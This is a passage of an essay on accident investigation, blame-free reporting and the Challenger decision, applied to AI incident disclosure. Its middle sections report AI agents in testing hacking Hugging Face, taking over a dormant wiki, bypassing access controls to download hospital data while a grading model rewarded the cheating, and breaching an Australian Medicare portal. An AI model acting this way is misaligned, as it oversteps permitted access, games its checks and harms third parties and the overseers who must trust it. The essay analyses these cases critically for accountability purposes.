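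Perrow thought adding safeguards would make matters worse, because backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious. People who can still decide whether to build can act on this advice, but the manager of an existing plant can do much less with it.

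Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept most of what Perrow says about complexity and backups, but think he overlooked most of the other ways to make a system safer. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, simplify a design, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Many of these measures make a system less complex. Engineers also don't have to predict every accident to limit the damage, since lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks.

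They also treat tight coupling as something designers choose. Air traffic control could easily be tightly coupled, but its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited how controllers hand aircraft between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can usually be corrected in time. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), an earlier and fuller version of the argument, adds that Perrow's classification fits the accident record badly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most accident-prone class and manufacturing in the least, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate and many refineries and chemical plants have high ones. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he may have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the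 theory circular.

The point about coupling is stronger than the one about accident rates. Nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, but Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that the many near misses on record could mean either that the safeguards were robust or that everyone was lucky. If coupling is a design choice, people can change it even in a system too complex to understand fully.

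Loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so somebody has to decide how much efficiency to give up. Dulac and colleagues regard this as a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not settle. Amazon made a small decision of this kind when it introduced a peer review rule after the Kiro outage, which slows the work down but gives someone time to catch a mistake. A developer racing its competitors may be unwilling to slow down. In that case the race is the obstacle, and the wider analysis has at least shown what to change.

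### Haddon's rule for choosing remedies

A systemic analysis may list dozens of causes, leaving a manager unsure where to start. William Haddon, the physician who first headed the US federal road safety agency, argued that the ranking of countermeasures need not follow the ranking of causes. In his view, people should choose the feasible measures that would prevent the most harm, even if those measures address a minor cause or none at all. For example, someone posting teacups can keep them from breaking by packing them well, without finding out who is likely to drop the parcel.

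*Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, a 1970s paper on injury prevention, cites studies which found that between half and three-quarters of the drivers who apparently started the crashes that killed them had been drinking. Anyone who ranked remedies by the size of the cause would begin with alcohol. Haddon's rule requires comparing measures against drinking with seat belts and roadside barriers, which also protect drunk drivers and their passengers.

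On this approach, a long list of causes gives people more places to intervene, without requiring them to intervene at every one. The rule doesn't inherently favour systemic remedies. If changing a model is the cheapest effective way to prevent a harm, the developer should change it, however many social causes the harm also has. The rule also doesn't settle who is to blame, because the person best placed to prevent the next accident may have done nothing wrong in the last one.

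### What wide analyses recommend

Systemic methods seem to produce more recommendations than narrower ones, and to direct more of them at people in authority. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* applied three methods to a road-rail collision in Bangladesh. CAST, the accident analysis based on Leveson's model, led to 36 recommendations. AcciMap, which charts contributing factors at each level of a system, led to 24. A method focused on human performance led to 10, all at the two lowest levels. This is evidence against the idea that a wide analysis leaves people with nothing to suggest, although 36 recommendations could be more than anyone will carry out.

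Hospitals usually investigate incidents with root cause analysis, which works backwards to the causes that investigators consider fundamental. According to PSNet's *Integrating systemic accident analysis into patient safety incident investigation practices* (2018), a summary on a US government website, researchers analysed one incident with both this method and Leveson's model. They found that Leveson's model gave more system-level solutions, while root cause analysis gave mostly remedies aimed at individuals.

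Both comparisons cover single events. A more realistic test came when England's National Health Service told hospitals to replace root cause analysis with systems-based investigations. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. The sample included every systems-based report the trust had completed in a year and seven older reports drawn at random from 28. The systems-based reports contained 135 recommendations in total, and the older ones contained 57.

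The researchers then graded each recommendation by how much it depended on people behaving differently. The lowest grade, administrative controls, covers measures such as training and new procedures. Above it are design controls, which build protection into the way people work, and then measures that remove the hazard. Administrative controls made up 89% of the systems-based recommendations and 82% of the older ones. The most common type under both approaches was a reminder to staff to follow existing policies or standards. One recommendation, which is hard to schedule or check, read in part, "Professionals should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity".

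These percentages make the new approach look slightly worse than it was. Because the systems-based reports made many more recommendations, they contained more of the stronger measures, 15 compared with 10. But seven reports are too few to establish a difference either way, and the two sets covered different kinds of incident. All the systems-based investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the older ones included a medication error and a case of aggression. The trust was also investigating fewer incidents in depth by the time of the systems-based reports, which may have left more time for each.

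Critics can fairly point out that much of the research on systemic methods stops short of remedies. *Designing System Reforms* notes that studies using these methods, in fields from aviation to disaster management, had concentrated on how accidents happen rather than on how to prevent them. An analyst can explain an accident very well and still leave the reader to work out what to do next.

### Weak remedies in hospitals

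Weak remedies are also very common when nobody has taken a wide view. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospitals' own investigations, nine of which involved root cause analysis. One of the 11, *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020), covered all 214 reports on the most serious incidents in Hong Kong's public hospitals over two years. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) analysed a random sample of 300 investigations of severe harm in three Australian states.

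All three used versions of a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A strong recommendation changes equipment or processes, for example by altering an electronic record so that only a senior doctor can relax the criteria for calling an emergency team. A weak one, such as a training session, relies on people remembering to act differently.

| Study | Recommendations | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
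| Lea and colleagues | 4,579, of which 3,262 fitted the scale | 7% | 65% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 | 2% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,006, some with more than one grade | 6% | 43% |

Training accounted for 61% of the recommendations in Hong Kong. In one case there, staff gave the wrong dose of an antibiotic, and investigators blamed unclear communication among a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist without explaining what had been unclear. They recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

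Almost every Australian report stated that the investigators had taken a systems approach, but few had. When Bowditch and colleagues classified the contributing factors, 47% concerned the people involved, 19% the organisation and 2% the external environment, which includes government budgets. Investigators had used AcciMap in only four of the 300 cases, and 32 reports attributed the incident solely to people. Leveson complains about this loose use of "systems". It allows a hospital to appear to have examined the whole system when it has again responded by training staff.

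Kwok and colleagues' figures suggest that finding systemic causes isn't enough to produce strong recommendations either. They classed 49% of the causes in the Hong Kong reports as system factors and 46% as staff behaviour, yet hardly any recommendations were strong. This is partly because they counted poor training as a system factor, so more training was a natural response to about a third of the system factors.

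All these grades are predictions about what will work. Lea and colleagues point out that such scales mostly come from other industries and have little evidence behind them in healthcare. None of the 11 studies reported comprehensively on whether similar incidents happened again. A redesigned record plausibly prevents more harm than a lecture, but nobody in this research followed up on both to compare their effects.

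### Why investigators fix less than they find

For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many stopped their analysis at what they called "preventable causes", where they could find a remedy that was practical at the time. Most of the pressures that led investigators away from fixing what they found resembled the organisational factors behind accidents more than errors in reasoning.

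Investigators misapply Haddon's rule when they test for feasibility while still looking for causes. Feasibility is a sensible test for choosing among remedies, but investigators who apply it earlier will never record the causes that are impractical to fix today. If ten hospitals each investigate a death and leave out a national staffing shortage because they cannot solve it, the health ministry may not learn that the shortage contributed to all ten deaths.

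Investigators have other reasons to recommend only modest changes. Lea and colleagues cite research in which investigators tried to protect reputations, and research suggesting that hospitals used incidents to support improvements already under way. Bowditch and colleagues describe investigators who doubted that managers would act on their recommendations, or who felt unable to recommend changes beyond their own health service. Many were clinicians with little training in analysing complex systems.

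The evidence therefore partly supports the critics. Looking at more of the system can produce long lists of weak recommendations, but hospitals that looked at very little of it produced weak ones too. It seems to matter more whether investigators have the expertise to design a remedy and enough authority to direct it at the right level.

### How framing affects support for remedies

Even if experts can find remedies, a systemic description might persuade everyone else that a problem is too big to solve. The best-known experiments on a similar question are about television news, and the political scientist Shanto Iyengar described them in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). Some participants watched episodic reports, which follow a particular person or event, and others watched thematic reports on the same issue, which describe general conditions and trends. He then asked them who was responsible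 for causing the problem and for solving it.

Viewers were more likely to hold poor people responsible for poverty after episodic reports, and to emphasise society and government after thematic ones. The effect varied by subject, and framing made little difference for unemployment. The wider account of poverty thus shifted responsibility towards institutions rather than removing it. But Iyengar measured whom viewers held responsible, not whether they thought the government could succeed. Holding "society" responsible also doesn't give any particular official a duty.

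Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who study behaviour and public policy, think action stalls when people focus on individuals instead of the whole system. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they argue that researchers, themselves included, have spent too long trying to improve individual choices about things like diet and energy use. This focus draws attention and support away from taxes and regulation, and companies that oppose regulation have encouraged it. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, people became less supportive of a carbon tax when also offered a policy of enrolling households in green energy by default. This drop disappeared when participants learned how little the default would achieve and the tax seemed less costly.

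The last result suggests that narrow remedies reduce support for wide ones mainly when people overestimate what the narrow ones do. A company can add a safety filter to its chatbot without weakening support for regulation, as long as the public has a realistic idea of what the filter does.

Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, transport, television news and climate policy, so applying it to AI means assuming that investigators and voters would behave similarly. An AI developer can update a model for millions of users in a day, which is much easier than rebuilding a railway crossing. Narrow technical fixes may therefore be more attractive, and sometimes better, in AI than in these other fields.

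### Intervening outside the model

People have already identified specific places to intervene outside the model for some AI harms, such as AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. A developer can try to stop its model from producing these images, but the harm also depends on where the training images come from, who hosts the results, how people find them and who profits.

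In 2024 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from companies at several of these points. Some payment companies agreed to help limit services to businesses that produce or publish such images. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agreed to ban software designed to make them. Microsoft agreed to test a way to remove copies of victim-reported images from its search results. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images and requires platforms to remove them when a victim gives notice.

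Haddon's rule helps in comparing these options. A company that compiles training data can check it against databases of images that victims have reported, which benefits every model trained on that data. Output filtering has to be repeated for every model, but it also catches newly generated images that no database contains. Victims' organisations are better placed than either company to decide what counts as abuse, because they have the relevant experience and no product to sell.

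None of these measures requires reforming the whole internet. But they were relatively easy to identify because the harm is specific and a victim can usually recognise it. A similar list would be much harder to draw up for a gradual loss of human control over AI, where people disagree about what the harm would look like.

Developers also tend to choose remedies that don't match the obstacles their own staff describe. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, synthesises research on why organisations struggle to build AI responsibly and finds four recurring barriers: engineers regard technology as neutral, lack the power to act on their concerns, see only their own part of a divided project, or work in a culture that gives ethics little weight. The paper then places these barriers and the usual remedies on a framework of four places to intervene in a system:

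- **Parameters:** the settings and algorithms themselves.
- **Processes:** the technical and social procedures people follow.
- **Pathways:** the rules, incentives and flows of information that govern those procedures.
- **Purpose:** the intentions and assumptions behind the work.

The barriers occur in all four places, but technical remedies such as checklists, audits and bias-detection software address only the first two. Ruster argues for adding sociotechnical remedies, which reach the other two. This result follows partly from the definitions, since Ruster describes sociotechnical approaches as often working across several levels. The result is also one researcher's synthesis of other people's studies, and it doesn't show that the broader remedies succeed. In the framework Ruster uses, changing an organisation's purpose has the greatest potential but is the hardest change to make, so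 critics are right that some systemic remedies are difficult.

The mismatch is still easy to see in the interviews Ruster draws on. Software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist. Many did nothing about them because they could not afford to lose their jobs, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or needed to stay with the company to keep a visa. Another checklist would not help these engineers much. Some changes to rules and incentives are modest. Widder and Nafus, for example, suggest that companies buying AI components use their contracts to require documentation of the model and fair pay for the people who label its data. A purchasing manager could put those terms in the next contract without first changing the culture of either company.

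## Does blame-free investigation shield AI developers?

Honestly reporting a mistake could once end a pilot's career, so aviation separated the people who investigate accidents from those who punish them. Software engineers who keep quiet to protect a job or a visa are in much the same position. Giving AI companies similar protection might persuade them to report more, or it might just let them escape punishment.

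### Learning and punishment in aviation

The principle comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation. It makes preventing accidents the only objective of an accident investigation and states that "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Leveson's CAST method has the same aim, and she calls blame "the enemy of safety." In its policy on investigations, IFATCA (2022), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, supports this approach for a practical reason, which is that controllers who expect discipline or a lawsuit are more likely to use their right to remain silent.

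Annex 13 restricts only the safety investigation. Employers can still dismiss people, licensing authorities can ground them, and courts can convict them. IFATCA wants its member associations to warn controllers that prosecutors could use any statement a controller makes to an investigation, and it strongly recommends legal advice after an accident.

Airlines and regulators depend on self-reports to learn about near misses. The psychologist James Reason describes a US scheme for this in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book on organisational accidents. Pilots send their reports to NASA because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days avoids both penalties. This protection excludes crimes, accidents, incompetence and anyone with a violation in the previous five years, and the FAA may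 still record that the pilot broke the rule. NASA's staff remove the pilot's identity from the report and destroy the original.

British Airways similarly promised its staff that it would consider discipline only if an employee had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague with the same training and experience would have taken.

### Drawing the line

Reason thinks a "no-blame" culture is neither feasible nor desirable. Front-line staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and an amnesty for them would make the disciplinary system look unfair. He recommends a just culture instead, which protects people who report honest errors but not those who act recklessly. To tell the two apart, he works through a series of questions about each unsafe act:

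1. Did the person intend both the action and the damage? That is sabotage or something close to it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? This is usually culpable, but less so if there was a medical reason. In 1975 a co-pilot misheard an instruction and nearly flew a Boeing 747 into the ground near Nairobi. He had been treating himself for a tapeworm with drugs that cause drowsiness.
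3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear and workable, this may be reckless. If nobody could get the job done by following it, the problem lies more with the system.
4. Would a peer with similar training have done the same in those circumstances? Reason takes this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. If the answer is "probably", blaming the individual is inappropriate.
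5. If a peer would have done better, had the organisation selected and trained this person properly? The technician whose wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason considers the error largely blameless. Without an excuse of that kind, it may be negligent.

Reason suggests that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless by this procedure.

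The answers can depend on who gives them. Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, seems to have knowingly broken a good rule against using phones, but other Uber drivers had broken it too, so perhaps many of her peers would have done the same. Uber's managers, a prosecutor and a group of safety drivers would probably disagree about whether it was workable to expect one person to watch an empty road for hours. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who decides is the more important issue, because people with authority draw the line between honest error and recklessness rather than discover it. An organisation should therefore settle in advance who will draw it. A company that does so alone has an interest in blaming people low in its hierarchy. Reason would give a "jury" of peers a role.

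Doctors have had a similar argument. In the 1990s the surgeon Lucian Leape persuaded many doctors that punishing mistakes mostly teaches people to hide them. In 2009 the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. For example, they argued that once a hospital has trained its staff and made hand washing easy, a doctor who keeps skipping it is making a choice, and they proposed penalties such as a short suspension from treating patients. Their argument doesn't justify punishing slips or errors caused by badly designed wards. It would also apply to managers who know about a hazard, have a workable fix and don't use it.

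### Does protection produce more reports?

Reporting rose under both aviation schemes. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, crews' rate of filing safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number of incidents rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995.

Reason thinks the formula works, and it probably does increase reporting. But neither scheme had a comparison group, and any new scheme may attract more reports as people hear about it. Both also combined protection from discipline with confidentiality and quick feedback, so it is hard to know how much the protection contributed. The fall in serious incidents could mean that flying became safer or that crews did not report the worst cases.

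The evidence that more reports lead to fewer accidents is weaker. Reason cites a Swedish study, mostly about accidents to individual workers, in which an incident-reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvements but no significant fall in the accident rate. In a follow-up study, people were trained to recognise critical incidents. The severity of injuries fell by 56%, but accidents were as frequent as before.

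British Airways also looked for problems without waiting for reports, by scanning its aircraft's flight data recorders for anything outside safe limits. If an event was serious enough, a union representative discussed it with the crew and withheld their names from management.

### Extending the protection to companies

AI developers can keep a log of what an agent did and search it later, so their investigations can work more like reading a flight recorder than relying on a pilot's confession. A company doesn't need to offer anyone immunity to read its own logs. Protection still matters for employees, such as an engineer who gave an agent too much access by mistake or one who notices that nobody is reading the logs. Reason's questions would work reasonably well for both.

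The substitution test, which asks whether peers would have acted the same way, works badly for the company itself. Its peers are other developers under the same commercial pressure, so the test could excuse any bad practice that was common enough. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Scientific American, the testing was not unusual. But OpenAI later said it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, and Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, concluded that it had lacked this before. Casper thinks such monitoring should be standard. If most developers lacked it too, OpenAI would pass the substitution test, but that would not make anyone else safer.

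A company also profits from the risks it takes and writes many of the procedures used to judge it. A pilot usually does neither, and is likely to be on board if the aircraft crashes.

An airline can avoid a fine under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program if it promptly reports an inadvertent violation, before the agency discovers it, and then fixes it to the agency's satisfaction. But the FAA also certifies the airline and can check the fix, and an independent agency investigates crashes. AI developers have no comparable licence to lose, so granting them immunity would remove one of the few means of putting pressure on them.

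Anonymity alone may not persuade companies to share much either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled for an assessment in early 2026, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's published reports on its own models. Companies taking part in the assessment anonymously shared two more. The sample is too small to prove anything, and the companies may already have published their best examples, but the result doesn't suggest that a lack of anonymity was all that stopped them from sharing more. The compilers also found that many incidents were hard to grade because the public accounts contained so little information.

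As a remedy, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should include and what information developers and deployers should keep so that investigators can request it. The recommendation on keeping information is more important if the company and the investigator have different interests, because a company that writes its own report also chooses what goes into it.

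### What AI developers have to report

California and the EU already require AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The provision most like just culture protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

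The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from tampering with a model or losing control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Most misbehaviour by agents will not meet this definition. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see only anonymised summaries.

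Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but these figures come from the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. OpenAI has signed the code, but one of its own incidents was hard to classify. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm.

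### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI has published more about its agents' misbehaviour than either law clearly requires, although outsiders forced it to disclose some of this. In August 2026 it released a technical report on the Hugging Face hack. The agents had been running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models, Fortune reported, and they behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that was possibly impossible. Other developers can use that finding. But two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the hack whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them, it refused to answer.

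It did know of at least one soon afterwards. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on the German wiki, where they had found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the reporting deadline.

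OpenAI published the first six reports under the new framework on 16 September, when it was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October the total was 19. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

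Some of the reports are candid. In one case that OpenAI rated "critical", an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second AI model that was grading the agent's work marked some of the responses correct. Rewarding cheating during training makes a model more likely to cheat again, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had suggested as a cause of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

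These changes are to the arrangements around the model, and some would have been hard to justify publicly without admitting what had gone wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, praised OpenAI for disclosing earlier that it had paused internal use of a model to build new safeguards. But he thought the safeguards did not fix the basic problem, because the model would still get around restrictions whenever it could to finish a task.

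But OpenAI decides which cases to publish and how to grade them. It did not immediately answer when Fortune asked which government's hospital data its agent had taken. In early October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more disclosures were coming but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). The public had no independent way to check his claim about their severity.

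### The Medicare portal breach

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fitted the Californian and European rules. OpenAI wrote that its risk assessments might draw on investigations of serious incidents where applicable. Three weeks later, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

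Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Dates in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The breach has happened, and OpenAI's security team records it by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knows, but has not told Services Australia |
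| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia has OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office does not know |

A 15-day deadline running from discovery would have shortened the delay by about two weeks. It wouldn't have affected the first 54 days, before a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" found the breach. A duty to monitor agents while they run would have made more difference. SB 53 also probably didn't apply, since nobody was hurt, and reports under either law go to officials in California or Brussels rather than to the Australian government.

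OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw it nearly 36 hours later in a daily check. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of a general mailbox. The agency then took several more days to confirm the vulnerability and escalate it. One can hold OpenAI responsible for its month of silence and still expect the agency to handle such messages faster.

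The email also described the incident narrowly, in a way that favoured OpenAI, much as Amazon's talk of user error had favoured Amazon. It reported that "an OpenAI model" had identified a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server. That was accurate, and the agency needed to know it, but it attributed the weakness to the government's software and the action to the model. An investigator using CAST would also ask who had let the agent use the live internet without the usual safeguards, and why the notice took a month.

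In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". It also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

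Nobody had promised OpenAI immunity, so a blame-free investigation can't have protected it. Late detection, narrow reporting duties and uncertainty about the criminal law did more to shield the company. Australia's review also wasn't fully independent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Prime Minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose handling of the email also needed review.

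## Do structural explanations of accidents excuse managers?

Even a fully independent inquiry can seem to excuse everyone if it attributes an accident to an organisation's culture. The best-known dispute about this concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its rocket boosters had failed, and hot gas burned through the joint. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather.

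The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident described managers who were under pressure to keep to a schedule, overrode their engineers and apparently broke NASA's rules by not telling their superiors about the dispute. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same view and chose the launch as an example of organisational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that about a year into her research she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed the rules. Commission members were angry, for instance, that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, concluded that the disaster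 resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

### How warnings became normal

Vaughan called the process behind the mistake the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. The booster's designers had not expected any damage to the O-rings, so the first erosion already departed from the design. Over the following years, the NASA and Thiokol staff responsible for the boosters repeatedly went through the same five steps:

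1. They found a sign of danger, usually on a booster that had returned from a flight.
2. They officially recorded it as a possible risk.
3. They analysed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

Each safe return then became evidence for the next review. Staff now compared new damage with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none. Their repairs also seemed to work. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) describes one of them, a heat-resistant putty.

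The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, describes one instance of this cycle. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, a backup. Engineers were alarmed at first, but then reasoned that they had seen such erosion before, that the backup was undamaged, and that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again. They knew they needed better data on temperature but did not treat the work as urgent, and the cold returned a year later.

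Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke the cycle. The first is that engineers and managers were used to trading safety against cost and schedule, because Congress had approved the shuttle on the promise that frequent commercial flights would largely pay for it. The second is "structural secrecy", her term for how the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from understanding what others are doing. At the lowest level of review, staff argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the time the assessment reached the top, it had been cut to two pages and ten minutes.

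The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA's managers found errors in them. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's staff left the line to confer, and a senior vice president told the other managers to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. Only the managers voted, and they approved the launch. People at the other two sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

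### The case against Vaughan

Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, thought Vaughan had used culture to explain what was an exercise of power. In his afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he argued that managers had used their authority to get the decision they wanted. The vote at Thiokol supports him. Vaughan does discuss power, but she mostly finds it in decisions that politicians and NASA's leaders had made years earlier. The two explanations are compatible. Mulloy believed the boosters were safe partly because damage to them had been accepted for years, and his position helped that belief prevail over the engineers'.

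Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The philosopher Robert Allinson made a similar complaint by titling his review of her book *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, with a subtitle that refers to the "inevitability of evil". But Vaughan has written that both shuttle accidents might have been prevented, because their origins were patterned and systemic rather than random.

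Allinson's later paper, *The Ethical Relevance of Risk Assessment and Risk Heeding*, objects to the phrase "risk management" because the phrase implies that a risk already exists and only needs handling, whereas the decision to launch Challenger created the risk. This is a good objection to NASA's talk of "acceptable risk", because the people who accepted the risk were not the ones who would die. The crew had been told that the cold was not a problem.

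Philosophers had been arguing about individual responsibility for the launch before Vaughan's book appeared. The business ethicist Patricia Werhane, whom Sanders discusses in *Assessing Responsibility*, recognised the institutional pressures but held that managers and engineers had both failed to take personal responsibility. She thought the engineers should have blown the whistle after their managers overruled them.

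Sanders replies that finding a culprit and preventing the next accident are separate tasks, and that people who have found a culprit tend to assume they have done both. Under his proposed minimum condition for guilt, a person is not guilty if anyone acting responsibly in the same post would have done the same. This resembles Reason's substitution test for pilots and technicians. Sanders adds that decision-makers must not have culpably neglected information they could realistically have obtained.

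After the Challenger accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted booster damage against temperature for every launch and found a clear relationship. Thiokol's engineers had the data for this chart but did not make it. They had a reasonable excuse, since they had only a few hours on the evening before the launch. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for the people who had decided over the previous year that temperature tests could wait.

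### What Vaughan says about blame

Popular accounts tend to present Vaughan as forgiving. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) reports that she "does not judge" and believes that no single individual was to blame. Her own position in the 1998 paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* is more complicated. She denies that anyone at NASA intended harm or knowingly broke rules over the boosters, and says the same of the political leaders who "set up the tragedy". But she writes of organisations in general that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm". Punishment can make them publicly accountable, or provide restitution or retribution.

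Vaughan doubts that punishment deters, because people who regard their conduct as normal do not expect a penalty. The usual argument for deterrence assumes that managers are "amoral calculators" who break a rule when they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence of such careful weighing in only two. Another study followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years and found that prison had not deterred them from reoffending. Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know little about how people decide to break rules at work.

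Punishing one manager also leaves the next one under the same pressures, and a fine can increase the financial strain that encouraged the violation. Vaughan would therefore supplement punishment with measures such as frequent visits by inspectors who do not share the organisation's assumptions. She also suggests that regulators hold top administrators accountable for what their subordinates do, even without a "smoking gun", by requiring them to match the organisation's goals to its resources.

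Vaughan's finding of "mistake, not misconduct" leaves open whether anyone at NASA or Thiokol was negligent, because people can be negligent without intending harm or breaking an internal rule. Her critics' case is strongest on this point, since readers can easily take the absence of misconduct to mean the absence of fault.

### Did NASA change?

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam insulation from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing during launch. The design did not allow for such foam loss, but NASA had seen it for years and classed it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing, and managers refused. As they had before the Challenger launch, managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

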